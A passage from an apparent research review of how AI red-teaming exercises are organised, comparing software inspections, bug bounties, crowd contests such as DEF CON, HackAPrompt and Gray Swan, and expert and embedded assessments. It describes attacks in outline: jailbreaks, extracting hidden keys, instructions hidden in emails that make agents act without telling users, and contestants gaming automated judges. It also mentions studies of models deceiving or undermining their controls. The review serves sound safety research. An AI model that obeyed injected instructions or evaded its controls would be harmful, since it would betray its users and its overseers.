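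Professional teams whose members had different jobs found 38 per cent of the known faults, compared with 21 per cent for the other teams. Among students, the figures were 51 and 35 per cent. Porter and Votta estimated that the three jobs together covered only about half of the faults on the checklist, so these teams found more faults even though their search was narrower. Students did no better with the checklist than with the general list, and professionals did worse.

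This is the best experimental support so far for giving each red-teamer a different risk area. However, the separate jobs included step-by-step procedures, while the checklist contained only questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work and how much from better instructions.

People can also divide the work themselves if they can see what others have done. Lowry and colleagues trained 439 novices in heuristic evaluation and put them into groups of three or six. In some groups, members could not see one another's reports, while in others, software showed them the problems other members had entered but they could not discuss them. The groups with the software reported fewer duplicates, and the difference was larger in groups of six.

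Microsoft expects a shared spreadsheet to reduce duplication, and the result supports this. Microsoft also expects people to get creative ideas from their colleagues' examples, which the fixation experiments call into question. Both findings can be true, because someone who avoids reporting the same peanut recipe may still stay in the same risk area. Fewer duplicates save time, but coverage rises only if people use that time to search somewhere new.

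The people in a group may matter more than how the group is organised. *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews* (Sauer and colleagues, 2000) uses psychological theories of group performance to explain the results of software reviews, and identifies individual expertise at the task as the main influence. The paper sets out propositions for future experiments, so it doesn't measure how much more an organiser would gain from recruiting better reviewers than from changing how they work together. Experiments that compare ways of organising testers still need to assign people at random, because a few skilled testers could otherwise make one arrangement look better than it is.

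### How much do evaluators agree?

Even experts who use the same method on the same software find different faults. Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen named this the evaluator effect, and in *The Evaluator Effect* (2001) they reviewed 11 studies of people looking for usability problems, such as a confusing menu. They measured the agreement between two evaluators by dividing the number of problems both found by the number at least one found. In the capture–recapture example, where two lists of 20 failures have 8 in common, the agreement is 8 ÷ 32, or 25 per cent. Average agreement in the 11 studies ranged from 5 to 65 per cent. Evaluators disagreed whether they were novices or experienced, and over severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

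Evaluators disagree even when they see the same thing, so looking at different parts of a program can explain only part of their disagreement. In an earlier experiment by Jacobsen, Hertzum and Bonnie John (1998), four evaluators watched the same video recordings of people using a program. Together they listed 93 different problems, of which only 20 per cent appeared on all four lists and 46 per cent appeared on just one. A red team could miss failures in the same way if a single judge reads each conversation, because the judge might not recognise a harmful reply.

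Usability researchers have used this kind of overlap to argue about how many testers a company needs. In 1993 Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer applied the formula for identical, independent searchers from the theory section. They put a tester's average chance of finding a given problem at 0.31, so five testers would find about 84 per cent of the problems. This result led to a popular rule that five testers are enough. Lowry and colleagues report that Nielsen and Landauer considered three to five people the best group size for heuristic evaluation, because larger groups duplicate too much work.

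Jared Spool and Will Schroeder objected in 2001 that the first five users in their tests of shopping websites had found only 35 per cent of the problems. Laura Faulkner (2003) tested 60 users on one program and drew random sets of five, ten and 20 from them. The average set of five found about 85 per cent of the problems that all 60 found, but one set of five found only 55 per cent and another found 99 per cent. The worst set of ten found 80 per cent, and the worst set of 20 found 95 per cent.

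Part of the disagreement comes from using one average chance for every problem. Suppose half of a program's problems are obvious and half are obscure, and a tester has a 0.57 chance of finding each obvious problem and a 0.05 chance of finding each obscure one. The average is still 0.31, but five testers would find 99 per cent of the obvious problems and 23 per cent of the obscure ones, or about 61 per cent overall. The five-tester rule was also meant for companies that test a design, repair it and test it again. A company that tests a model only once before release has more reason to worry about obscure failures.

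### Bug bounties and the value of another searcher

In a bug bounty programme, a company invites outsiders to look for security faults and pays for valid reports. The company usually pays only the first person to report a fault, so searchers have a financial reason to avoid duplicates. AI developers have run similar prize competitions.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) analysed public programmes on HackerOne, a website that connects companies with people who search their software for bugs. Each searcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme, however long they continued. Programmes benefited from recruiting many people, and searchers did better by moving between programmes. Maillart and colleagues favour the explanation that each person has a particular set of skills and habits, which lets them find some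 bugs but not others.

They also found that the chance of finding a bug fell with time since a programme's launch, roughly in proportion to 1/t⁰·⁴. By this formula, the chance on day 100 is about 40 per cent of the chance on day 10. Some of the decline occurred because searchers left for newly launched programmes, so it doesn't measure how quickly software runs out of bugs. Bugs found later earned higher rewards on average.

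For a red team with a fixed budget, this favours hiring ten people for ten hours each over two people for fifty hours each. However, the evidence is observational, and companies with more software or larger rewards may both attract more searchers and have more bugs to find. New people also need time to learn the system, and they add less if they search in the same way as the existing testers, as in the example of the sixteen testers like Ana.

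### Ten professionals on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides unusually detailed data on overlap between testers' findings. Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paid ten cybersecurity professionals a flat $2,000 each to attack a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They asked each professional to work at least ten hours within four days of access. The professionals each used their own virtual computer and sent their findings directly to the researchers, so their results can be pooled like those of a nominal group.

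Ten people found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, and each person made between 3 and 13 valid findings. Two of the vulnerabilities were each found by most of the ten, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. The appendix lists 69 valid findings, which gives a redundancy of about 1.4 findings per vulnerability (69 ÷ 49).

Eight people took control of a Windows machine through a remote-access device that required no password, and six got into a server-management system that still had its factory password. If these were the two widely found vulnerabilities, the other 55 findings cover 47 vulnerabilities, at least 39 of which were found by only one person. The Good–Turing method then gives a better than even chance that the next finding from a similar professional would have been new.

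The two people with 13 findings each appear to have had none in common, judging by the titles in the appendix, and together they found 26 of the 49 vulnerabilities. Nine of one person's findings were about outdated software with known weaknesses. The other person's findings included badly set file permissions, weak encryption and flaws in web pages. This second person had done a lot of research on the network before receiving the virtual computer, which may have helped.

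People with different habits can still share a tool or an assumption that hides a fault from all of them. An older server accepted the same factory password, but modern browsers wouldn't open its login page because its encryption was out of date. All ten professionals missed this vulnerability. Two versions of an AI agent built by Lin and colleagues found it because they used a command-line tool that could connect despite the outdated encryption.

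Finding some vulnerabilities depended on whether a person followed up a clue. One professional noted that a directory server looked worth investigating but never returned to it, although others reported its weakness. Time at the keyboard did not predict success. Some people started automatic scans and came back for the results, while others searched by hand as the scans ran.

Lin and colleagues studied only testers who worked separately, so they measured overlap between testers but not the effect of contact between them. The low overlap may also be partly due to the size of the network, since ten people with ten hours each could spend much of their time on different machines.

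### Random replies and disputed harms

Overlap is harder to interpret when the target is a language model. Two people who send the same request to a server usually get the same response, but a model may give Ana a dangerous recipe and refuse Ben. Suppose they each try the same ten attacks once, and each attack works 30 per cent of the time. On average, each person would find three attacks that work, but only 0.9 of the 5.1 found between them would be found by both. Their overlap would be about 18 per cent, even though they tried identical attacks.

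An organiser who saw only their findings might conclude that Ana and Ben brought different skills. To check, the organiser could have someone run each person's prompts several times, including the ones that didn't work at first. If Ben's peanut request works on the third attempt, he had the same idea as Ana but was less lucky. Repeating the prompts would also reveal model failures that the first attempts missed, with little extra work.

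A penetration tester can show that a password works, and a red-teamer can show that a recipe contains peanuts. But people may reasonably disagree about whether a reply on dieting would encourage an eating disorder. If a group settles such questions by consensus in a meeting, it may throw out a finding that only one member has the knowledge to recognise. Security professionals also differ in their judgements. In the study by Lin and colleagues, a directory server exposed about 27,000 users. One person rated the finding as informational, while the researchers graded it critical.

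The inspection researchers could calculate the share of faults each team found because they knew of 42 in one document and 26 in the other. Nobody has a comparable list of a language model's failures, which may appear or disappear whenever developers retrain it. Researchers could partly solve this problem by training a model to have a set of known failures and asking teams to find them. They could then measure what teams gain and lose by meeting, although planted failures might be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

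## Records of large crowd exercises

Organisers who want wide coverage often recruit a large crowd, but extra people add little if they all search in the same way or if a few people do most of the searching. Records of crowd exercises show how much people's efforts differ. These records come from red-teaming itself, unlike the laboratory and software studies, but none of the exercises had a smaller or differently organised group attack the same model for comparison.

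### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise by Anthropic in unusual detail. The researchers recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, both websites for finding paid online work. These crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say something harmful. Today's models are far stronger, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the exercise still shows how a crowd divides its effort.

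Each worker read open-ended instructions with a few example topics, wrote a short description of their plan, then talked to the chatbot for about four turns. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave each message two chances to expose a failure. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, they succeeded about 35 per cent of the time.

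The workers acted alone and didn't see one another's attacks, so they resembled a nominal group, except that they had all read the same examples. About 50 of them made about 80 per cent of the attacks, an average of roughly 620 each, compared with roughly 28 each for everybody else. Ganguli and colleagues estimated how good each worker was at eliciting harmful replies and found that some were particularly effective. Adjusting for skill and for the number of attacks didn't change their main comparisons between models, but we can't tell from this whether the busiest workers tried many kinds of attack or repeated a few.

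Some workers clearly reused a template and changed a word or two each time, which produced many attacks from one idea. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, whether or not they tried anything new, and Ganguli and colleagues point out that this kind of payment encourages people to work fast.

The researchers mapped all the attacks to see what the crowd had tried. They used a language model to turn each conversation into a long list of numbers that reflected its content, then reduced the lists to two dimensions so that similar conversations appeared close together. They read samples and labelled the clusters by hand. Some clusters were predictable, such as attempts to get offensive or discriminatory remarks. Less predictable ones included a small cluster about animal abuse and another in which people sought misinformation in subtle ways. In a cluster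 of 916 attacks, people sought personal information. The map is good evidence that the topics varied, but it can't be used to count distinct failures, because one cluster may contain many failures or hundreds of copies of one.

Reviewers also labelled a random sample of 1,000 attacks, giving each up to two topics from a list of 20. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were less common, perhaps partly because the instructions encouraged workers to choose topics within their own tolerance for upsetting material. Protecting workers this way is reasonable, but the most distressing topics may then need separate testers with special support. Reviewers often chose "other", so the list didn't cover everything the crowd had thought of.

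The crowd of 324 people made nearly 39,000 attempts but still missed some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs, although the models had learned partly from computer code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, also found successful kinds of attack that were absent from the published data. The researchers had considered mentioning code in the instructions but kept them open to encourage creativity, and they were unsure how to balance specific guidance with creative freedom.

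### Disagreement about success

Three reviewers rated each attack in the sample of 1,000. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement among these reviewers and the worker who had made the attack using Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa for the four raters was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the five-point ratings were reduced to success or failure, and to 0.55 when the worker was also left out. Even then, the number of attacks judged successful depended considerably on the rater.

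Some attacks were also hard to judge without training. A worker who asks about explosives or illegal drugs needs to know some chemistry to tell whether the reply is dangerous or nonsense. Ganguli and colleagues did not know which workers had such expertise, and suggested asking specialist organisations to test those areas.

The researchers could not examine the effect of workers' backgrounds. Only 115 of the 324 workers completed a demographic survey, and because the researchers collected the data anonymously, they could not connect the answers to the attacks. The exercise therefore provides no evidence on whether a more diverse crowd finds more kinds of failure.

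### DEF CON 2023: short sessions and a fixed list

In August 2023, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reported that 2,244 people had tested models from eight organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. The event lasted two and a half days. Contestants had 50 minutes to perform 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

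The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations, of which participants submitted 6,384 for grading. Judges accepted 2,702, or 42 per cent, although the slides put the acceptance rate at 45.39 per cent. The winner scored 510 points with 21 accepted submissions, and the next two contestants had 19 and 18. These three made only 2 per cent of all accepted submissions.

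The short sessions probably prevented a few people from dominating the results, as a few had in Anthropic's exercise, but they also left little time to find failures that require patience. The totals work out to about eight conversations per person.

Participants still concentrated on certain tasks, with just over half of all conversations on six of the 21. The most popular task, getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, had 2,350 conversations, almost as many as the six least popular tasks combined. Only 414 conversations went to finding harmful behaviour that appeared in another language but not in English, and 191 to finding cases where a model treated majority and minority groups inconsistently.

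People may have chosen tasks that were easy to understand, quick to attempt or likely to bring success. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports success rates of 76 per cent for producing bad mathematics (1,668 conversations), 61 per cent for false geography (1,069 conversations) and 45 per cent for false legal information (435 conversations). The tasks with higher success rates had more conversations, which fits the idea that people prefer easy targets, but three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

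Even so, the fixed list had an advantage over open instructions. Every task received at least 191 conversations, whereas none of Anthropic's crowdworkers tried to get harmful code. An organiser who knows that a risk area matters can put it on the list rather than rely on a larger crowd to think of it.

The list also included separate tasks for copying and novelty. In one, participants had to reproduce a known attack. In another, they had to get a harmful reply without using any of the techniques on the organisers' handout. The two tasks attracted similar numbers of conversations, 643 and 678 respectively. Separating them is a sensible way to use examples, since contestants can learn from the handout but can't get credit for novelty by copying it.

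The number of accepted submissions is a poor guide to the number of distinct failures. If a failure means one task on one model, the 21 tasks and 8 models allowed at most 168 failures, so redundancy (accepted submissions per distinct failure) was at least 16. A finer definition of a failure would lower that figure. Successes are also hard to compare across models. According to the organisers' report, whose executive summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra safeguards. A success on one could therefore take far less work than a success on another.

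The event was somewhere between a nominal and an interacting group. People received individual scores, but about 2,500 were queuing in the hallways before the doors opened on the first day. Those who had finished could easily have passed tips to those still waiting, though nobody recorded how often this happened.

### DEF CON 2024: fewer reports and more evidence

The following year, the organisers instead wanted reports with enough evidence to persuade the model's developer. They explained in AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that a single bad reply can show where to look but isn't a proper evaluation of a model. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants submitted 200 reports over two days about OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and received $7,400 from a prize fund of $10,000.

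Participants had to show that OLMo systematically failed to behave as documented, but many instead submitted single prompts that had got past its safeguards. To avoid discouraging them, the judges began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure on the first day. The $50 payments attracted a flood of similar entries that people could mass-produce. By the end of that day, the judges had stopped paying for single prompts that only evaded the safeguards.

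The small payments had both effects on one participant, a security engineer. He first made a series of single-prompt attacks, then became frustrated when the rules changed. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate general failures and earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early payments. They recommend that organisers keep small rewards to maintain motivation, but limit them.

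The vast majority of reports concerned OLMo's ability to block harmful content. Many had the same cause. The organisers had connected the model to its safety filter in a way that was more permissive than they had expected. If a developer can fix many of the reported problems with one change, the number of reports greatly overstates how much the exercise found.

A participant with a background in policy research noticed that the documentation seemed to endorse using OLMo for legal advice, then showed that the model readily gave such advice and was sometimes wrong. The developers changed the documentation. This is only one anecdote, but the theory of coverage predicts such results when someone with different habits joins a group of hackers.

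The judges' workload also limited the exercise. Each report was a small scientific argument, so the judges checked it quickly first, sent most reports back at that point, and fully reviewed only those that passed. CSET (2024) reports that the judges worked nonstop all weekend. McGregor and colleagues suspect the judges could assess all 200 reports partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds. A more varied crowd would probably have submitted reports on medicine, law or foreign cultures that needed other experts to judge. Organisers who recruit a more varied crowd therefore need more varied judges too.

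Participants worked on individual reports, but judges and volunteers gave them a lot of personal advice. The judges could therefore have passed ideas from one participant to another even if the participants never spoke. McGregor and colleagues suggest that future events publish successful reports on a leaderboard, to inspire participants and to save judges from explaining and removing duplicates. Like Microsoft's shared spreadsheet, a leaderboard might reduce duplicates but also draw participants towards the kinds of failure already on it.

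### HackAPrompt: teams and scoring

Online competitions attract far more attempts because people can continue for weeks. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest with more than 2,800 participants from over 50 countries and $37,500 in prizes. In ten challenges, contestants tried to make a model output a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers chose these targets because they were harmless and a computer could check them. The contest could therefore reveal many ways of reaching the same result, but not many kinds of harm.

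People tested 560,161 prompts in an online practice area, and 7.7 per cent of them worked. Of the 41,596 prompts they formally submitted, 83.2 per cent worked. The submissions therefore show little of the searching that people did, since most people sent in only prompts that had already succeeded. Red teams that record only their findings also lose this information about failed attempts.

Contestants could choose between three models, and the scoring influenced their choice. The organisers expected most people to use GPT-3, the default, but it received only 10 per cent of the practice prompts. ChatGPT, which earned double points, received 49 per cent. FLAN-T5, a Google model with its own $2,000 prize, received 41 per cent. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to these rewards, though some contestants also found FLAN-T5 easier to fool in the early challenges.

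The rules also gave more points for shorter prompts. Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days, and nobody solved the last. Much of the remaining effort probably went into improving scores on challenges already solved, which fits with prompts becoming shorter near the deadline. These attempts were useful to contestants and produced data for researchers, but they couldn't increase coverage of the ten challenges.

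People could enter in teams of up to four. Some of the top three teams built tools that let members share prompts and test them in large numbers. Contestants could also follow a live leaderboard and attend help sessions on a Discord server with more than 20,000 members. The contest therefore resembled a nominal group made up of many small interacting groups, with some contact between them.

It isn't clear how much the teams learned from each other. Several found the same solution to one challenge. After one team discovered a new technique, leaderboard scores rose significantly, but other teams may have copied it or found it themselves. The practice prompts are anonymous, so researchers can't use them to compare teams with individuals or to measure how much of the work the most active contestants did.

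### Gray Swan's competitions

Gray Swan's contest with the UK's AI Security Institute was larger still. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The contest covered 22 models and 44 target behaviours, such as disclosing a patient's records. By the end, participants had got every model to produce every target behaviour.

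There were 44 × 22 = 968 combinations of behaviour and model, so contestants averaged about 64 successes for each one. If each combination counts as one failure, the contest had full coverage and a redundancy of about 64. Had the judges also separated failures by method, there would have been fewer duplicates, but not necessarily many fewer, because Zou and colleagues found groups of nearly identical prompts that had worked for at least five behaviours with only small changes.

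The leaderboard gives a rough idea of how much the crowd added to what its best members found. Each of the top five had 924 "unique breaks". Gray Swan doesn't define the term in its results, but 924 is 21 × 44, the score someone would get by producing all 44 behaviours on 21 of the 22 models. If that is what these five people did, each covered about 95 per cent of what almost 2,000 people covered together. The top ten together had 8,955 breaks, at least 14 per cent of the total.

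These results don't show that Gray Swan could have hired one person instead of running a large open contest. Nobody knew in advance who the best five would be, and such a contest is one way to find them. The leading contestants may also have learned from others. But if a contest has a fixed list of targets and runs long enough, a very able person may complete nearly all of them, and the main benefit of the crowd is then a larger collection of attacks on the same targets.

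The contest offered prizes for several things, including the number of breaks, speed and being the first to break a particular combination. The organisers also introduced new behaviours each week for four weeks. A prize for being first encourages people to look where nobody has succeeded, while a prize for quantity rewards reusing what works. Everyone could compete for both, so the results can't show how either affected variety.

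Some contestants also adapted to the automated judges that assessed most submissions, satisfying the judges' rules without producing the harmful behaviour. The 62,000 successes therefore include an unknown number of false positives. Contestants could appeal rejections, but had no reason to appeal when a judge wrongly accepted an attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on concentration since Anthropic's. It describes a three-week contest on the same platform, with $40,000 in prizes. Contestants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email, and tried to make the agent act on them without telling its user. Excluding exact duplicates, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

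The 50 contestants with the most attempts made about 88 per cent of all attempts, and the 50 with the most successes made about 88 per cent of the successful attacks. The 50 most active contestants averaged about 4,800 attempts each, and the other 414 averaged about 80. If the same 50 people led both rankings, they had about the same success rate per attempt as everyone else, and had more successes because they tried more often.

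Dziemian and colleagues also looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in at least three scenarios, and found five. The four groups that worked in the most scenarios each came from a single person. One person's template accounted for 63 attacks and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, on nine models. The fifth group came from nine people, who may have copied one another or already known the same technique.

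The researchers removed an attack only if it exactly matched another on the same model and scenario, so changing one letter was enough to create a new entry. They recognised that some people used a single strategy repeatedly, but weren't sure how to remove this repetition and left it in.

Total successes on each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. Contestants could have produced this pattern by finding new failures at a steady rate or by reusing a template that reliably works. On several models the line became steeper for a while, possibly because people had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. To know whether the search was running out of new failures, the researchers would need to plot distinct failures against attempts.

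The contest spread effort across models by showing them to each contestant under random false names and in a random order, with the first on the list selected by default. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 people. Organisers could also randomise the order of risk areas to avoid the uneven attention seen at DEF CON in 2023.

### Registered, active and successful participants

The number of people who sign up can also be larger than the number who take part. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered for a ten-day contest, but only 217 took part. About 98 per cent of the active participants solved the introductory task, and about 34 per cent, or 74 people, solved the last and hardest one.

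Many teams that register for competitions also record no successful attack. According to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), 163 teams registered and contestants held 137,063 conversations, but only 35 teams broke any of the 44 defences. Some of the others may have registered only to build defences. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses records from Crucible, an online platform that DEF CON also used in 2024. Fewer than 2 per cent of messages succeeded, and 41.1 per cent of users never solved a challenge.

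People who never succeed add nothing to the list of findings, though their attempts provide some evidence about what a model can resist. They may also give up on difficult areas and move to easier ones, which a live leaderboard could encourage. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a team contest, the leaderboard showed how many teams had solved each level. In one set of 12 levels, the number ranged from 23 to none. Teams could use these counts to find levels that others were solving, if they wanted points quickly, or the unsolved level, if they wanted to stand out. The contest had no comparison group without a leaderboard, so we can't tell which response was more common.

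### Do larger crowds cover more?

The records are easiest to compare side by side:

| Exercise | Participants | Recorded attempts or reports | Successes | Concentration | Contact between participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 | 38,961 attacks | About 35%, self-rated | About 50 people made 80% of attacks | Close to a nominal group |
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | 2,702 | Top three made 2% of accepted submissions | Individual scores, one venue |
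| DEF CON 2024 | 495 | 200 reports | $7,400 in rewards | One person earned 32% of the money | Individual reports, advice from judges |
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | 560,161 practice prompts | 43,295 | Unknown | Teams of up to four, leaderboard, Discord |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | Top ten made at least 14% of breaks | Individual scores, leaderboards |
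| Gray Swan, 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | Top 50 made 88% of attempts | Individual entries |

The exercise with the most participants did not have the most attempts, and the exercises used different measures of success. The table can't show that a larger crowd finds more distinct failures, because the exercises have no comparable counts of them.

Concentration may matter less than it seems. Suppose ten people make 1,000 attempts on the meal-planning system, and each can find only five failures, however many attempts they make. Studies of bug bounties suggest that individual searchers have such limits. Assume also that no two people can find the same failure, that 100 attempts are enough for someone to find all five, and that 25 attempts yield half of them on average. If everyone makes 100 attempts, the group finds 50 failures. If Ana and Ben make 400 attempts each and the other eight make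 25 each, Ana and Ben find 10 failures and the others find 20, for a total of 30.

This invented group therefore found 20 fewer failures because its attempts were concentrated among a few people. Yet the eight occasional participants found two-thirds of the failures with a fifth of the attempts. An organiser who looked only at the number of attempts might decide they were hardly worth recruiting. If all ten people could find only the same five failures, Ana alone would have found them all, and neither the size of the crowd nor the division of work would have mattered.

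The real exercises probably fall between these extremes. Anthropic's map and the policy researcher's report at DEF CON suggest that people in a crowd bring different ideas. The reused templates, the many $50 entries and the 64 successes per combination show that attempts can grow much faster than the number of distinct failures. In most of these exercises, organisers paid for volume, speed or success on a list of targets, so contestants had little reason to look for a new kind of failure once they had found one that worked.

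An easy target can shorten the search further. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) lists 58 techniques and more than an hour to success in English, compared with one technique and immediate success in Khmer. The goal was to extract a hidden string, so red-teamers had no reason to try a second technique after the first had worked. The Khmer version may still have had as many weaknesses as the English one, or more.

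Researchers could use existing records to measure what each additional participant contributes. They could group the successful attacks into distinct failures, draw random sets of 10, 50 and 200 participants, and count the failures each set found, much as Faulkner did with users of a single program. They could then repeat the count without the 50 most active people. If the count hardly changed, the occasional participants would have found most of the same failures. A sharp drop would mean that many of the failures had been found only by those 50 people, in which case recruiting several hundred more occasional participants might uncover fewer new failures than recruiting one more committed participant.

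## Reports and interviews from expert and mixed teams

Anthropic's crowdworkers sometimes did not know enough chemistry to tell whether a reply was dangerous or nonsense. AI companies therefore also recruit specialists, and hospitals and universities have put doctors in teams with computer scientists. An expert can help a red team by thinking of requests or recognising harms that the other members would miss.

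Suppose the meal-planning system sometimes suggests a week of spinach dishes to people who take warfarin, a blood thinner that the vitamin K in spinach can counteract. Any tester who asks about blood thinners has a 40 per cent chance of getting such a menu. Ana has only a 10 per cent chance of noticing the problem, so her chance of reporting it is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 per cent. A pharmacist who notices it 90 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of reporting it. With ten independent testers like Ana, the chance that at least one reports it is 34 per cent, slightly less than for the pharmacist alone. But if three of them passed all their conversations to the pharmacist, the chance would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.6³), or 71 per cent. In this invented case, the team gains most from an expert reading other people's conversations.

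### How AI companies choose outside experts

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that the company's staff usually choose the first subjects to test, because they have seen early results and know what the new model is likely to do better. OpenAI then recruits people to suit those subjects. The priorities included natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias in pictures for the image generator DALL-E 3. The company may also consider people's education, age, gender, location and languages.

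A subject that the staff overlook may therefore have no expert assigned to it. Ahmad and colleagues say that outsiders help broaden the list, and OpenAI often gives them open-ended instructions for exploratory work. Red-teamers who tested the spoken version of GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it replied. OpenAI then built safeguards and tests for this.

Experts may also receive different versions of a model, so two experts who think alike could report different failures. Those who test an early version without safeguards can see what the model is able to do, but some of the failures they find will be gone by the time of release. Testing the finished product after release shows what users will encounter, but too late to protect the first users.

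Each red-teamer records their own findings, usually listing the prompt and reply, the type of risk, a severity rating and the reasons for it. Ahmad and colleagues don't give team sizes or say whether red-teamers see one another's findings, so it isn't clear whether these experts are closer to a nominal or an interacting group. They warn that disclosing a previously unknown way around a model's safeguards could help malicious users. A company that restricts such information among its testers would also make their searches more independent, but they would report more duplicates.

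OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red-teaming, which tests particular safeguards, from "subject-matter expert probing", which assesses what a model can do. In one example of probing, specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, then scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. These scores measure how useful the model is to someone with bad intentions, but don't show how many different failures it has.

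OpenAI also pays for evaluations by outside organisations, which apply their own methods. This should make their findings overlap less than if they all followed the company's procedure. The organisations sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications before release, so others may not be able to measure the overlap.

### Outside assessors in 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, earlier outside evaluations had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence from the company and expertise in testing advanced models among its requirements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic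 gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, company equipment and access to internal tools.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement and sets out what each will study. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

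Only part of this work is red-teaming, but the division of subjects among the four organisations resembles the software inspections in which each reviewer had a different job and the team found more faults. This division should limit duplication, but a second organisation may never look at the same evidence, so there will be little overlap from which to estimate what they all missed.

The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessment pilot control contact with its employees more closely than contact between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers access, staff approval, redactions and how to settle disputes, but does not mention exchanging results with the other three assessors. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two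 of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Von Arx has a point about coverage, since an employee may know of a risk that no outsider would think to look for. But employees could also pass on the company's view of which risks matter. An assessor could reduce that danger by first making an independent list of what to test, then interviewing employees and adding to it.

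Readers may still learn little about how assessors reached their conclusions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not a red-teaming exercise, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings.

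### Doctors and engineers at the same table

Academic teams tend to publish more about their exercises. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at Stanford University with 80 participants, including doctors, engineers, and medical and engineering students. Every table had at least one clinical expert and one computer scientist. The organisers asked for questions that a health worker might put to a chatbot, and ruled out artificial attacks such as telling the model to act as a racist doctor. They supplied invented medical notes so that participants could ask complicated questions without writing a case from scratch.

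The teams produced 376 different prompts. Chang and colleagues ran each one on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023, and later on GPT-4o. Of the 1,504 replies, 303 (20.1 per cent) were inappropriate. About half of these contained false information and a third showed bias. Fewer had safety or privacy problems, and some had more than one kind of problem. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

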